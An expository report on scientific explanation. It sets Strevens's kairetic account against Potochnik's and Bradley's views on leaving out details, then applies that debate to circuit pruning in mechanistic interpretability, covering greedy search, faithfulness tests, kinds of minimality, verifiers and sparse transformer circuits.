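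The equations did better in a 2023 study of nasal bacteria. *When does a Lotka-Volterra model represent microbial interactions?* concludes that they are an acceptable approximation for bacteria growing together, although they miss a slowdown in the growth of some *Staphylococcus* strains after about six hours. The study attributes the slowdown to a probable change in metabolism and treats it as a starting point for further research.

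Ecologists, then, do open black boxes, and they learn from it where a general equation holds and why it fails elsewhere. This supports Strevens's view that a closed box leaves something unexplained. But these ecologists stopped at chemicals and resources without going on to physics, and it is hard to see what they would have gained by doing so.

In a similar case from neuroscience, the Hodgkin-Huxley model explains nerve impulses by the opening and closing of channels in the cell membrane, but the original version didn't describe how molecules open and close them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Carl Craver considers the original model a mere sketch for that reason. Yet philosophers who want this much detail usually consider an explanation complete once it reaches the molecules, even though variations at the quantum level would also make some difference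 to the impulse.

Sometimes a lower-level explanation even explains less. Sober suggests that the particular carcinogens in tobacco smoke explain lung cancer better than smoking does. But according to the encyclopedia, any single carcinogen accounts for only some of the cases, while smoking makes a difference to most of them. The carcinogen may well be the deeper explanation of one patient's tumour, but citing only one carcinogen to explain the high rate of lung cancer among smokers would leave out much of the cause.

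Dimarco (2021), in *Wishful intelligibility, black boxes, and epidemiological explanation*, gives epidemiologists a further reason for caution. Knowing some of the steps between a cause and a disease can make the connection seem intelligible, and this may mislead scientists about how stable it is in other circumstances. Her argument is about scientists' judgement, so it bears more on when they should investigate those steps than on whether the steps are part of the explanation.

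In *Concreteness and abstraction in everyday explanation*, Bechlivanidis, Lagnado and colleagues (2017) tested whether people prefer explanations that mention only abstract difference-makers, and found that participants preferred concrete detail. This is weak evidence about science, since the explanations were everyday ones, but it makes it risky to base the case for abstraction on what people find intuitively satisfying.

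Potochnik seems right that scientists don't think explanations have to end in physics. Her stronger claim, that an explanation is often better when it leaves out how a mechanism works, is true for some questions. An ecologist who wants to know why hunting both predator and prey leaves more prey needs the general pattern, and a spider's anatomy wouldn't help. But an explanation of why such different animals follow the same pattern can't just presuppose that they do.

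Potochnik has since gone further in *Antireductionism Has Outgrown Levels*, her chapter in the collection edited by Robertson and Wilson, where she argues that the idea of levels of explanation has misled philosophers. If she is right, "deeper" can't simply mean "at a lower level", because there is no single hierarchy of levels.

### The case against omission

Strevens and Potochnik disagree about which details to leave out, but they agree that leaving some out can improve an explanation. Darren Bradley rejects this in *Should Explanations Omit the Details?*, where he argues that making an explanation more informative always improves it, and that philosophers have misread the cases in which omitting details seems to help.

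He divides an explanation into a *base*, which describes the particular circumstances, and a *link*, which connects circumstances of that kind to the outcome. In one of his examples, Bob coughs during a concert and annoys the conductor, who would have been just as annoyed by anybody else's cough.

| Part | Less informative | More informative |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Someone coughed | Bob coughed |
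| Link | If Bob coughs, the conductor is annoyed | If anyone coughs, the conductor is annoyed |

Omitting Bob from the base only loses information, but omitting him from the link makes it more informative, because a conditional is stronger when its "if" part is easier to satisfy. "If anyone coughs" covers Bob and everybody else in the hall. Bradley therefore recommends a detailed base ("Bob coughed") with a general link ("the conductor is annoyed if anyone coughs").

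This gives a new answer to the case of Sam, who is vomiting after eating a carton of raw eggs. The link may cover both eggs and vodka, since someone who knows that either would make Sam sick knows more than someone who knows this only about eggs. The base records that Sam ate eggs, so no rule against combining unlike causes is needed. Similarly, a single link could cover every firm that bids as the equilibrium requires, while the base records how each firm came to do so.

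Bradley also finds that several famous arguments for high-level explanation compare it with a low-level description that isn't more informative. In one, someone heats water in a sealed glass until it boils and the glass cracks. "The water was boiling" seems to explain the crack better than "molecule A hit the glass with a momentum greater than z". The sentence about molecule A leaves out all the other molecules, though, and A might have been moving unusually fast by chance. A fair comparison would be with a description of enough molecules to imply that the water was boiling, and that description explains the crack at least as well.

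The same point applies to a case that Bhogal uses to support high-level explanation in *Difference-making and Deterministic Chance*. John Arbuthnot, an eighteenth-century doctor, found that male births had outnumbered female births in London for 82 years running. A list of the physical causes of every birth would not seem to explain this pattern. An evolutionary explanation does much better. Selection tends to produce equal numbers of males and females at maturity, and since more boys die in infancy, it favours a surplus of male births.

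Bradley could agree that the bare list is a poor explanation, but say that this is because it lacks a general link. Someone who had both the list and the evolutionary theory would know everything the evolutionary biologist knows. The example shows that the theory contributes something the list doesn't, but not that including the list makes the explanation worse.

Bradley is more critical of black boxes than Potochnik is. A term such as "poison" or "sleeping drug" picks out a thing by what it does, and Bradley argues that links containing such terms are often nearly empty. "Sleeping drugs put people to sleep" is true whatever the world is like, whereas "Drugs that act on these receptors put people to sleep" is informative because it could have been false. "Predators eat prey" is also empty, but the Lotka-Volterra equations escape this criticism because they include a definite claim, that the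 number of kills is proportional to xy, which ecologists can test and which is sometimes false.

### Socrates's left hand

Bradley's view becomes hard to accept when he applies it to the base. If more information always improves an explanation, the best explanation of Socrates's death from hemlock should mention which hand he used to hold the cup. Bradley accepts this and thinks it seems wrong only because people have limited time and attention. He thinks the complete explanation should contain every true sentence.

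Bradley tries to make the result easier to accept by imagining a person who believes in Dexter, a god who gives the antidote to anyone who drinks hemlock with the right hand. This person knows that Socrates was right-handed and can't understand why he died. Learning that Socrates used his left hand this time would help them understand. Bradley concludes that every fact improves the explanation, since any fact might help somebody with suitable beliefs.

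But Dexter doesn't exist, and Socrates would have died whichever hand he used. The fact about his hand reconciles the death with a false belief, and telling the person that there is no such god would be just as useful. Bradley distinguishes what makes an explanation objectively better from what makes it useful to a particular audience, and the audience's mistaken beliefs matter only to its usefulness. His example gives no reason to think that the left hand helps explain the death in the objective sense that he and Strevens both have in mind.

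His more basic argument is that being informative makes any belief better. "1 + 1 = 2" is true but tells us very little, so something besides truth must make beliefs worth having. This is plausible for beliefs in general, but it doesn't follow that every valuable belief belongs in the explanation of every event. The colour of Socrates's sandals might interest a historian of clothing even though it has nothing to do with why he died. If it were part of the explanation, so would be the pull of the courtier's body on the sultan's poison, and the problem the kairetic account was meant to solve would return.

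Bhogal also objects that good explanations in the special sciences constantly leave out difference-makers, whereas Strevens says that an explanation should include them all. A geneticist, for example, explains why certain peas are smooth by saying that both parent plants carried two copies of the variant for smoothness. A mutation could still have made the peas wrinkled, so the physical facts that prevented one also made a difference, but the geneticist leaves them out.

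These facts determine whether a pea is smooth or wrinkled, which is exactly what the geneticist is explaining, so the difference they make is not small. They matter in every pea, because they determine whether a mutation occurs. Bhogal concludes that difference-making must come in degrees, and that measuring it requires a kind of probability that applies even if physics is deterministic. Given the parents' genes, nearly every possible arrangement of the small details leads to smooth peas, so the genes make most of the difference.

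Strevens could put the absence of mutations into the framework, or say that the geneticist explains why the peas were very likely to be smooth. Both replies change the question slightly. In his chapter in Robertson and Wilson's collection, he declines to take a side on the related question of whether a model that gains accuracy by adding low-level detail can explain more than the high-level model. If it can, scientists sometimes lose explanatory power by leaving out details, and accept that loss to get a model they can use.

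### Marking what matters

The broken window from the earlier example can be explained in two ways. The first explanation is the kernel, which gives only the minimum momentum and the general link between it and the breaking. The second contains everything in the kernel and adds that the object was a red 0.5 kg rock travelling at 10 m/s, that its colour made no difference, and that its exact mass and speed mattered only by giving it enough momentum. Nobody who understood the second explanation would be confused about why the window broke.

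If we remove the remarks about what made no difference, and with them the general link, we get a list that includes both the rock's redness and its speed, with nothing to show which one mattered. That list is worse than the kernel, although it has more detail about the rock. So an explanation has to separate the relevant from the irrelevant. Leaving out the irrelevant is the simplest way to do this, but marking it as irrelevant would work just as well.

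Bradley's own scheme does some of this marking. When the base is "Bob coughed" and the link is "if anyone coughs, the conductor is annoyed", the derivation uses the fact that somebody coughed but not the fact that it was Bob. The part it uses is close to Strevens's kernel. The remaining dispute is whether the unused part belongs to the explanation or merely accompanies it, and the case of Socrates's hand favours Strevens.

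Abstraction can also deepen an explanation, but the gain comes from showing what different systems have in common. Physicists explained why magnets and fluids such as carbon dioxide behave alike near their critical points by showing that the differences between the materials don't affect that behaviour. This was a discovery about both materials, and removing details from a description of carbon dioxide would not have revealed it. Leaving out detail is not enough to explain something, since "something happened to the carbon dioxide" leaves out even more and explains nothing.

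Showing that a detail doesn't matter usually takes some knowledge of the process it belongs to. Two ecologists might write down the same Lotka-Volterra equations for the same lake when only one of them has measured how much the predators eat when prey are plentiful. Both have left out the same details, and both have the right explanation if the predators never get full at the prey densities found in that lake, but only the ecologist who took the measurements has any reason to think the explanation is right.

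## How is a neural network pruned to a minimal circuit?

Researchers who prune a neural network also want to discard whatever makes no difference to a behaviour, and they can test each omission by running the network without that part. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, describe this search for a minimal circuit as one half of *mechanistic interpretability*, the field that tries to identify the algorithms that trained networks carry out. The other half is saying what each part of the circuit computes.

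*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes the standard search for a minimal circuit. Computer scientists call it *greedy* because it removes every component it can and never puts one back.

1. Treat the network as a graph of connected components, and start with the whole graph as the circuit.
2. Visit the components in some fixed order. Patch the current one, and leave everything dropped earlier patched too.
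3. Compare the output with that of the whole network.
4. If the two differ by no more than a set amount, drop the component. Otherwise, put it back.
5. Stop after the last component. Whatever remains is the circuit.

The comparison is the *faithfulness test*, and the largest difference it allows is the *tolerance*. A circuit that passes is *faithful*.

Suppose that components a, b, c and d add 5.0, 1.5, −1.2 and 0.3 to the score that a network gives to "cat" for a certain photo, so that the whole network's score is 5.6. The tolerance is 1, and patching a component with zero removes its contribution. If the search visits d first and a last, it goes like this:

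| Component visited | Score without it | Difference from 5.6 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | 5.3 | 0.3 | drop |
| c | 6.5 | 0.9 | drop |
| b | 5.0 | 0.6 | drop |
| a | 0 | 5.6 | keep |

The circuit is a alone. But if the search visits b first, removing it lowers the score to 4.1, which is 1.5 too low, so b stays. Removing c would then raise the score to 6.8, which is too high, so c stays as well and the circuit is a, b and c. The order matters because b and c partly cancel each other out, so whether the search can remove one of them depends on what it has already removed. Hadad and colleagues follow the common practice of starting near the output and working back towards the input.

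In 2023, Arthur Conmy and colleagues published ACDC, which automated this search for language models by removing one connection at a time. In 2024, Adithya Bhaskar and colleagues' *edge pruning* treated the choice of connections as a single optimization problem.

The choice of faithfulness test has a large effect on the size of the circuit. Hadad and colleagues pruned a network of 34 neurons that recognizes handwritten digits, using three tests on the same images. The circuits averaged 12.6 neurons when the score for the correct digit had to stay within 2 of its original value, 5.2 when the correct digit only had to keep at least half of its lead over the runner-up, and 25.6 when the scores for all ten digits had to stay within 4 of their original values. So the minimal circuit for an image depends on which aspect of the output has to stay the same, and how closely.

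### Four kinds of minimality

Even with a fixed test for faithfulness, a faithful circuit can be minimal in at least four senses. Hadad and colleagues illustrate them with a network of six components and two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂. The network's output is the *exclusive or* (XOR, written ⊕) of its components, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise.

| Component | What it computes | Value for inputs 00, 01, 10, 11 |
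|---|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| v₂ | x₁ | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| v₃ | x₁ | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| v₄ | x₁ ⊕ x₂ | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| v₅ | x₁ ⊕ x₂ | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| v₆ | x₂ ⊕ x₂ | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Whole network | x₂ | 0, 1, 0, 1 |

The output always equals x₂, because v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and v₆ is always 0. Removing a component means setting it to 0. The test has no tolerance, so a faithful circuit must output x₂ for all four inputs.

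| Kind of minimality | What it requires of a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks it | v₁ to v₆ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The whole network is quasi-minimal because it would always output 0 without v₁. This is a very weak requirement, since one indispensable component is enough to satisfy it, however many useless ones the circuit also contains. (Hadad and colleagues use v₁ to v₅ as their example, but that circuit is locally minimal as well.)

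No single component can be removed from the circuit of v₁, v₂ and v₃ by itself. Without v₂, for example, the circuit computes x₂ ⊕ x₁, which is wrong whenever x₁ is 1. But v₂ and v₃ can be removed together, because they only cancel each other out.

The circuit of v₂ and v₄ computes x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂), which equals x₂. Neither component can do this alone, so neither is superfluous. But the circuit is twice as large as it needs to be, since v₁ computes x₂ by itself. Removing components can't turn the larger circuit into the smaller one, because the two have no component in common.

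Whatever order it follows, the greedy search here removes only v₆, because no other component can then be removed by itself. It stops with five components when one would be enough. Criteria for circuits in language models can have a similar weakness. Niels and Iván show in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* that a circuit can meet the criteria of faithfulness, completeness and minimality that Kevin Wang and colleagues proposed in a study of GPT-2, even when a smaller circuit also meets them.

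### When greedy removal is enough

Hadad and colleagues consider a more thorough search that goes through the remaining components repeatedly until a complete pass removes nothing. This search always ends with a locally minimal circuit. In the cat example, where the earlier search stopped with a, b and c, it would remove c on the second pass and b on the third. It doesn't help with the XOR network, because the superfluous components there can be removed only in pairs.

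The search can do better if the faithfulness test is *monotonic*, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The XOR test is not monotonic, because v₁ alone is faithful, adding v₂ makes the circuit unfaithful, and then adding v₃ makes it faithful again.

With a monotonic test, a single greedy pass always reaches a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the pass ended with a circuit C that contained a smaller faithful circuit. Pick a component of C that is not in the smaller circuit. When the pass reached that component, the current circuit still contained all of C, so removing the component left a circuit that contained the whole smaller one. By monotonicity, that circuit was faithful, so the pass would have dropped the component. This contradicts the assumption that the component is in C.

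The result may still not be the smallest faithful circuit in the network. To look for it, Hadad and colleagues use *blocking sets*, groups of components whose removal from the whole network breaks its behaviour. If the test is monotonic, a faithful circuit has to contain at least one member of every blocking set. Suppose that removing a breaks the behaviour, as does removing b and c together or c and d together, and that every other blocking set contains one of these three. The smallest faithful circuit then consists of a and c. When a researcher has found only some of the blocking sets, the same calculation gives a minimum size for any faithful circuit.

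### How hard is it to find a minimal circuit?

Trying every possible circuit is rarely practical. A network with 34 components has about 17 billion subsets, and one with 72 has nearly 5 × 10²¹.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether a cleverer method could avoid this explosion. They studied multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that also form part of the transformers used for language. Deciding whether such a network has a faithful circuit of at most a given size, for just one input, is *NP-complete*. No known method solves every case of such a problem in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. If the circuit must be faithful for all inputs, the problem belongs to a class that they think is harder still.

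The problem remains hard even when the network has only a few layers. Approximation is hard too, as Adolfi and colleagues show that, on standard assumptions, no efficient method can guarantee a circuit with at most some fixed number of components more than the smallest.

A quasi-minimal circuit for a single input is easy to find, for example by binary search. The search lists the components in some order and removes the first half. If the remaining circuit is still faithful, the search tries removing more of the list, and otherwise it tries removing less. It halves the range of possible cutoffs each time, until it finds one where the circuit is faithful but removing the next component would make it unfaithful. For 72 components this takes about seven tests, while a greedy pass takes 72 and repeated passes could take more than 2,600.

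Adolfi and colleagues use these results to explain the mixed record of methods such as ACDC. ACDC is fast, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. They think this is why its circuits often contain superfluous components, fail on data not used to find them, and vary with the settings.

This explanation is plausible but not conclusive, because the results concern the worst case. A trained network might have structure that makes its minimal circuits easier to find than those in a network designed to make them hard to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility, though they think the evidence so far is against it.

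### Checking a whole range of inputs

Researchers usually test a circuit on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues tested whether circuits that pass such tests remain faithful when the inputs change slightly. They used four small image networks: the digit recognizer (trained on a dataset called MNIST), one that classifies photos of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10), one that recognizes German traffic signs (GTSRB), and one that helps steer aircraft along a runway (TaxiNet). The components were neurons in the digit recognizer and *filters* in the other networks. Each filter detects one small pattern anywhere in the image.

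For each network, they took at least 100 groups of three images and ran the greedy search twice on each group, patching with zero both times. One search tested faithfulness only on the three images. In the other, a program called a *verifier* had to prove that the circuit stayed within the tolerance for every image that differed from one of the three by at most a small amount in each pixel.

A verifier works with ranges instead of single images. If a neuron adds up two pixels that each lie between 0.4 and 0.6, its value lies between 0.8 and 1.2 for every such image. The verifier carries these ranges through both the whole network and the circuit, and works out how far apart their outputs could be. If the ranges are too wide to be conclusive, it splits the problem into cases and tries again, up to a time limit.

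| Network | Components | Average size, sampled test | Average size, verified test | Average time, sampled test | Average time, verified test | Sampled circuits faithful over the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.23 s | 50 min | 46.5% |
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.31 s | 10 min | 19.2% |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.11 s | 17 min | 27.6% |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 3 min | 9.5% |

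All the circuits from the verified search were necessarily faithful over the whole range, because the search dropped a component only when the verifier had proved that the circuit would stay faithful without it. The percentages for the sampled search exclude the 1 to 5 per cent of cases in which the verifier ran out of time.

The verified circuits needed few extra components. On MNIST, they had on average about four neurons that the sampled circuits lacked, and were missing about one that the sampled circuits had. A larger circuit was not always safer. For one group of traffic signs, a sampled circuit of 35 filters failed while a verified circuit of 26 passed. The sampled searches therefore seem to have picked too few components and some of the wrong ones.

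But the verified circuits grow quickly as the range of permitted changes widens. When Hadad and colleagues allowed five times as much change to the MNIST images, none of the sampled circuits passed, and the verified ones grew to about 29 of the 34 neurons. On TaxiNet, doubling the permitted change left 7.9 of the 8 filters in the average verified circuit. Such a circuit has hardly been pruned, and it is still verified only for inputs close to three images.

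### Checking every reachable patched value

Any test of faithfulness also depends on the values used for patching. Suppose a component outside the circuit has an activation of 1.0 on an image, and the network multiplies this by 2 and adds the result to the score for the correct class. The test tolerates a change in the score of up to 0.5. If the component's average activation is 1.1, patching with the average changes the score by only 0.2, and the component seems irrelevant. But if slightly different images can raise the activation to 1.3, patching with that value changes the score by 0.6, and the circuit fails.

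Hadad and colleagues therefore verified circuits over every *reachable* patched value, meaning every value that the components outside the circuit take on some image in a given range. They joined two copies of the network. One copy processes an altered image, and its activations supply the patched values in the other, where the circuit processes the original image. The verifier must then prove that the circuit's output stays within the tolerance for every altered image in the range.

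Depending on the network, 38 to 58 per cent of the circuits that the greedy search found by patching with zero passed this check. When the search patched with average values, 33 to 63 per cent passed. These figures leave out undecided cases, which made up as much as 31 per cent on CIFAR-10. A search that used the verifier at every step produced circuits of similar size that all passed, but it took about 90 minutes per circuit on CIFAR-10.

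The requirement to cover every reachable value is less demanding than it sounds, because the altered images all lie close to the original. On MNIST, the verified circuits were smaller than those found with zero patching, at 17 neurons against 20. A value taken from a nearly identical image is close to the component's real value, so it often disturbs the output less than zero does. If no alteration were allowed, the patched values would be the real ones and even an empty circuit would pass, so a proof over a narrow range is less informative than one over a wide range. In one later run on MNIST, the search did remove every component, and Hadad and colleagues excluded that run.

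Checking reachable values also helps make the test monotonic. Suppose a circuit must be faithful for every image in one range and for every patched value reachable from a second range that includes the first. When we add a component to the circuit, we replace its patched value with the value it actually has on the image being processed. That value was already among the permitted patches, so the circuit can't produce any output that it couldn't produce before, and the largest possible error can't increase.

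This reasoning also requires that reachable values can be combined freely. If one component can be 0 and another can be 1, some image must produce both at once. The XOR network doesn't meet this condition, because v₂ and v₃ are always equal. The circuit with only v₁ passes, since the patched values of v₂ and v₃ come from the same input and cancel. If we add v₂, it follows the real input while v₃ follows another one, so they may no longer cancel, and the larger circuit fails. If the test let the components outside the circuit vary independently of one another, v₁ alone would fail too, and the smallest faithful circuit would have five components (all except v₆, which is always 0) instead of one.

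Neurons in trained networks often vary together, so the guarantee of subset-minimality may not strictly apply. The greedy search still did fairly well when Hadad and colleagues compared methods on 50 individual MNIST images, requiring faithfulness over both ranges. The halving method was the fastest but produced larger circuits. Some of the greedy circuits were as small as the lower limit calculated from blocking sets, so if the test was monotonic for those images, no smaller faithful circuit existed. These results are more encouraging than the worst-case results of Adolfi and colleagues, but a network of 34 neurons is weak evidence about one with billions of weights.

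### A circuit in a language model

Verifiers can't yet handle large language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead trained language models that would be easier to prune. A *weight* is the strength of a connection between two parts of a network. They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

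They then looked for the circuits behind 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. In one, the model has to close a quotation with a single or double quotation mark, whichever opened it.

Their search attaches a switch to every component, down to single neurons and the individual channels through which layers exchange information. An optimizer adjusts all the switches together, rather than one by one, to reduce a weighted sum of the model's error on the task and the number of components still on. Components that are off are held at their average activation over the training data. Finally, the search picks the smallest number of components that reaches a set level of error, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of roughly 86 per cent.

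This differs from the faithfulness tests described so far because it measures how well the circuit does the task, not how closely it agrees with the whole model. A circuit that did the task better than the model, or in a different way, would pass. Gao and colleagues therefore tried the reverse experiment, in which they patched only the circuit's components and left the rest of the model intact. The model then did much worse on the task, so it seems to rely on those components.

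The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those the same method found in ordinary models of similar ability. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 components and 9 connections. An early layer contains one neuron that detects an opening quotation mark and another whose activation is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later layer contains an attention head, which moves information between positions in the text. It uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the position where the closing mark belongs.

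The search left in a few components that had almost no effect, so its circuits were not yet minimal. Gao and colleagues removed these components by hand for the three tasks they studied closely, spending about a day on each circuit. One task was to decide whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. Two layers of the model were sending nearly the same signal, so the researchers deleted one and strengthened the other to compensate. A search that can only delete components could not have done this. They warn that such adjustments can hide a component's other functions, though they found little sign of this here.

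The bracket circuit also led to a successful prediction. The circuit estimates how deeply nested a list is by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The complete model and ordinary models of similar ability all made this mistake. This is better evidence for the circuit than its score on the original task, because nobody had used long lists to find the circuit.

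Gao and colleagues acknowledge that patching with averages is a weak test. A stricter test would replace each omitted component's activation with any value it takes on the training data, and in early experiments this was much harder for their circuits to pass. Hadad and colleagues measured a similar problem in image networks, but over a far narrower range of inputs.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way. The advantages of sparse models don't seem to carry over to ordinary ones. According to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models have an explanation of their own, which is not true of ordinary models. Sun and Toneva point out that when the task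 is as broad as predicting the next word of any text, searching an ordinary model for a circuit may return the whole network.

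## Does pruning a circuit carry out the kairetic procedure?

The comparison in this section is this report's own analysis, not a published view. Pruning comes closest to the eliminative version of Strevens's procedure, which deletes statements but can't weaken them, though pruning only roughly matches even the deletions.

### The explanandum and the starting model

A network's output on one input is an event, whereas a pattern across inputs, such as closing quotations with whichever mark opened them, is a regularity. The input supplies the initial conditions, and the weights serve as the laws. An explanation of a regularity leaves out initial conditions, so it can include only the weights and whatever is true of all the inputs the regularity covers. An explanation of one output can also include particular activations.

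The starting causal model is the network's whole computation: every weight, every activation on the input, and the rule by which each component computes its activation. Nobody could write down such a model for most events, but anyone with a network's weights can do so for the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) contrasts networks with weather, brains and economies on this point, because researchers can measure and change every number inside a network exactly.

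Millière and Buckner (2024) argue in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that a complete mathematical description of a language model would, on its own, be useless for explaining what the model does in a specific context. Strevens can agree, because on his account an explanation has to be extracted from the full description.

Strevens's crude notion of causal influence also has a close counterpart in Geiger and colleagues' definition of a *parent*. One variable is a parent of another if, for at least one way of fixing everything else, changing the first changes the second. By this definition, nearly every component influences a network's exact output.

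However, Strevens takes his causal influences from fundamental physics, and a computation is not a piece of physics, since the same network can run on chips with quite different circuitry. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it and the physical implementation. They place the hardware at the level of implementation, while a circuit belongs to the level of the algorithm. In Strevens's terms, people who study circuits put the hardware into the framework, so differences between chips don't count against cohesion. He would regard the resulting explanation as less deep than one that also showed how a chip multiplies, but engineers can already explain that, so leaving it out loses little.

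### Does a circuit follow the causal process?

Causal entailment requires a circuit to follow the process that produced the output. Patching one component can change what later components compute, so a circuit may reach the right output through activations that never occurred, even though it seems to follow the process because its retained components pass numbers along in the same order as in the whole network.

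Suppose that component m adds 1 to a score, and that a backup, r, adds 1 only when m is inactive. On the actual input, m is active and r is inactive. A greedy search that tests m first sets it to zero, which activates r. The score stays the same, so the search drops m. It must then keep r, so the final circuit contains only r, which contributed nothing on the actual input. The simple counterfactual test made the same mistake about the prince's cannonball when his mother was waiting with another. The kairetic procedure avoids this mistake because a derivation through r would have to include the false statement that r was active.

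In other cases the false activations do little harm. Suppose that p is 1 and q is 0.5, c computes p + q, d computes p − q, and the output is positive if c + d is more than 1.6. Then c is 1.5, d is 0.5 and their sum is 2. Setting q to zero makes c and d both 1, but their sum is still 2. A search can therefore drop q, although the circuit then contains the wrong values for c and d.

Both circuits fail Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard of *explanatory faithfulness*, which requires the activations at each layer to match the network's closely, whereas *behavioural faithfulness* requires only the same outputs. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) similarly defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation represents a model's true reasoning process.

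Strevens would reject the circuit that contains only r. In the other case, he would agree that q made no difference, because c + d equals 2p whatever q is, but he would replace the false values of c and d with the true statement that they add up to 2p. Matching every activation is therefore a stricter requirement than his, though it is a useful safeguard against circuits like the first.

### Patching is not removal

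Suppose a network's output is positive when the score 3a + 0.1b − 1 is above zero, and on a certain input a is 1 and b is 0.4. The score is 2.04. Setting a to zero would lower it to −0.96, so a search keeps a. Setting b to zero would lower it only to 2, which is still positive, so the search drops b.

In the kairetic procedure, deleting the statement "b is 0.4" leaves b's value open instead of setting it to zero. With a at 1, the score is 2 + 0.1b. If b could be −25, the score could be −0.5, so it would no longer follow that the output is positive. The statement can't be deleted, but it can be replaced with the much weaker "b is above −20", which is all the explanation needs about b because any such value makes the score positive.

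This weakened statement rules out interference by b, just as "nothing slows or deflects the rock" rules out interference in the explanation of the broken window. A circuit diagram that omits b depends on the same condition without stating it.

Now suppose that b always lies between 0 and 1, because the network passes it through a function that squeezes any number into that range. The way the network is built then guarantees that b is above −20. The explanation therefore leaves out b's exact value and everything that helped to determine it, since nothing earlier in the network could have pushed b out of its range. Pruning gives the right answer about b's value in this case, but only because of that range.

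The choice of patched value can also decide whether pruning keeps a component. Suppose the output is positive when the score 3a + 0.1b − 3.5 is above zero, where a is 1 and b is always between 9 and 11. If b is 10, the score is 0.5. Patching b with zero lowers the score to −0.5, so pruning keeps b, but patching it with its average of 10 changes nothing, so pruning removes it. The kairetic verdict is that b had to be above 5, which doesn't depend on any replacement value.

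Hadad and colleagues report that critics consider zero arbitrary, because a component may never have had that value during training. Using the average instead avoids this problem, but in the example it hides b's steady contribution of about 1 to the score.

Patching with a fixed value therefore resembles idealization. A researcher can use the false statement "b is zero" to tell other people that b's value made no difference. But a physicist who ignores air resistance normally has some reason to think it unimportant, whereas a researcher first patches b to find out whether its value matters, and only then can use the patch to communicate the result.

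Testing every value that b can reach comes closer to removal. For an input x, Hadad and colleagues write the requirement as

|f_C(x | α) − f_G(x)| ≤ δ for every reachable α,

where f_G is the output of the whole network, f_C is that of the circuit, α is a set of values for the components outside the circuit, and δ is the tolerance. In the original example, where the true score is 2.04 and b can be anything from 0 to 1, the largest difference is 0.06. Patching b with zero produces a difference of only 0.04.

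This supports treating the tolerance as a form of accuracy, because Strevens also judges a model that entails a range of outcomes by its worst case. The tolerance is simpler than his standard in one way, since a circuit either passes or fails, and a gain in generality does not change the result.

Even this test isn't quite removal, because its result depends on a range that someone has to choose. A full explanation would have to state that range or derive it from the network.

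Whether b matters may also depend on whether the explanandum is an event or a regularity. If b lies between 0 and 1 and a is 1, b's value doesn't affect whether the output is positive. But when a is 0.32, the score is 0.1b − 0.04, which is positive only if b is above 0.4. The sign depends on b in the same way whenever a is between 0.3 and one third, with a different cut-off for each value of a. An explanation of the network's behaviour over all inputs would have to include b if any input put a in that range. A search on a sample without such inputs would drop b.

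### Weakening what stays

Once b is removed, the circuit consists of a, with an activation of 1 and a weight of 3. The kairetic procedure continues after pruning stops. If b is never negative, the output is positive whenever a is above one third, or, if a is 1, whenever the weight is above 1. Most generally, the weight times the activation has to exceed 1. A weight of 30 with an activation of 0.1 would also have worked, just as a heavy, slow rock could have broken the window.

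A circuit with its trained weights is therefore too specific in the same way as the eliminative explanation of why the window broke, which counted a mass of exactly 0.5 kg as a difference-maker. The remaining components may all matter, but most of their weights are more exact than necessary.

Pruning also has the eliminative procedure's other fault, which is that its results depend on how we divide up the facts. Suppose c and d are again 1.5 and 0.5, but now come straight from the input, so there is no separate q to remove. The output requires their sum to be more than 1.6. Setting either to zero brings the sum below 1.6, so pruning keeps both. But the difference between them is irrelevant to the output, and if we describe the same two numbers by their sum, 2, and their difference, 1, we can drop the difference.

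This is a practical problem because, as Geiger and colleagues point out, networks typically seem to represent a concept by a pattern across many neurons, and the same neurons help represent other concepts.

These limits shouldn't be blamed on pruning alone, because researchers usually do the weakening afterwards, when they interpret the circuit's parts. For example, describing a neuron in OpenAI's sparse language model as positive for double quotation marks and negative for single ones leaves out its exact values.

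### Does causal abstraction supply the weakening?

*Causal abstraction* is a mathematical theory of when a simple model correctly describes a complicated one. Geiger and colleagues propose it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. Both models consist of variables and rules for calculating them. The complicated, low-level model L might have a variable for every neuron, while the simple, high-level model H might have only three or four.

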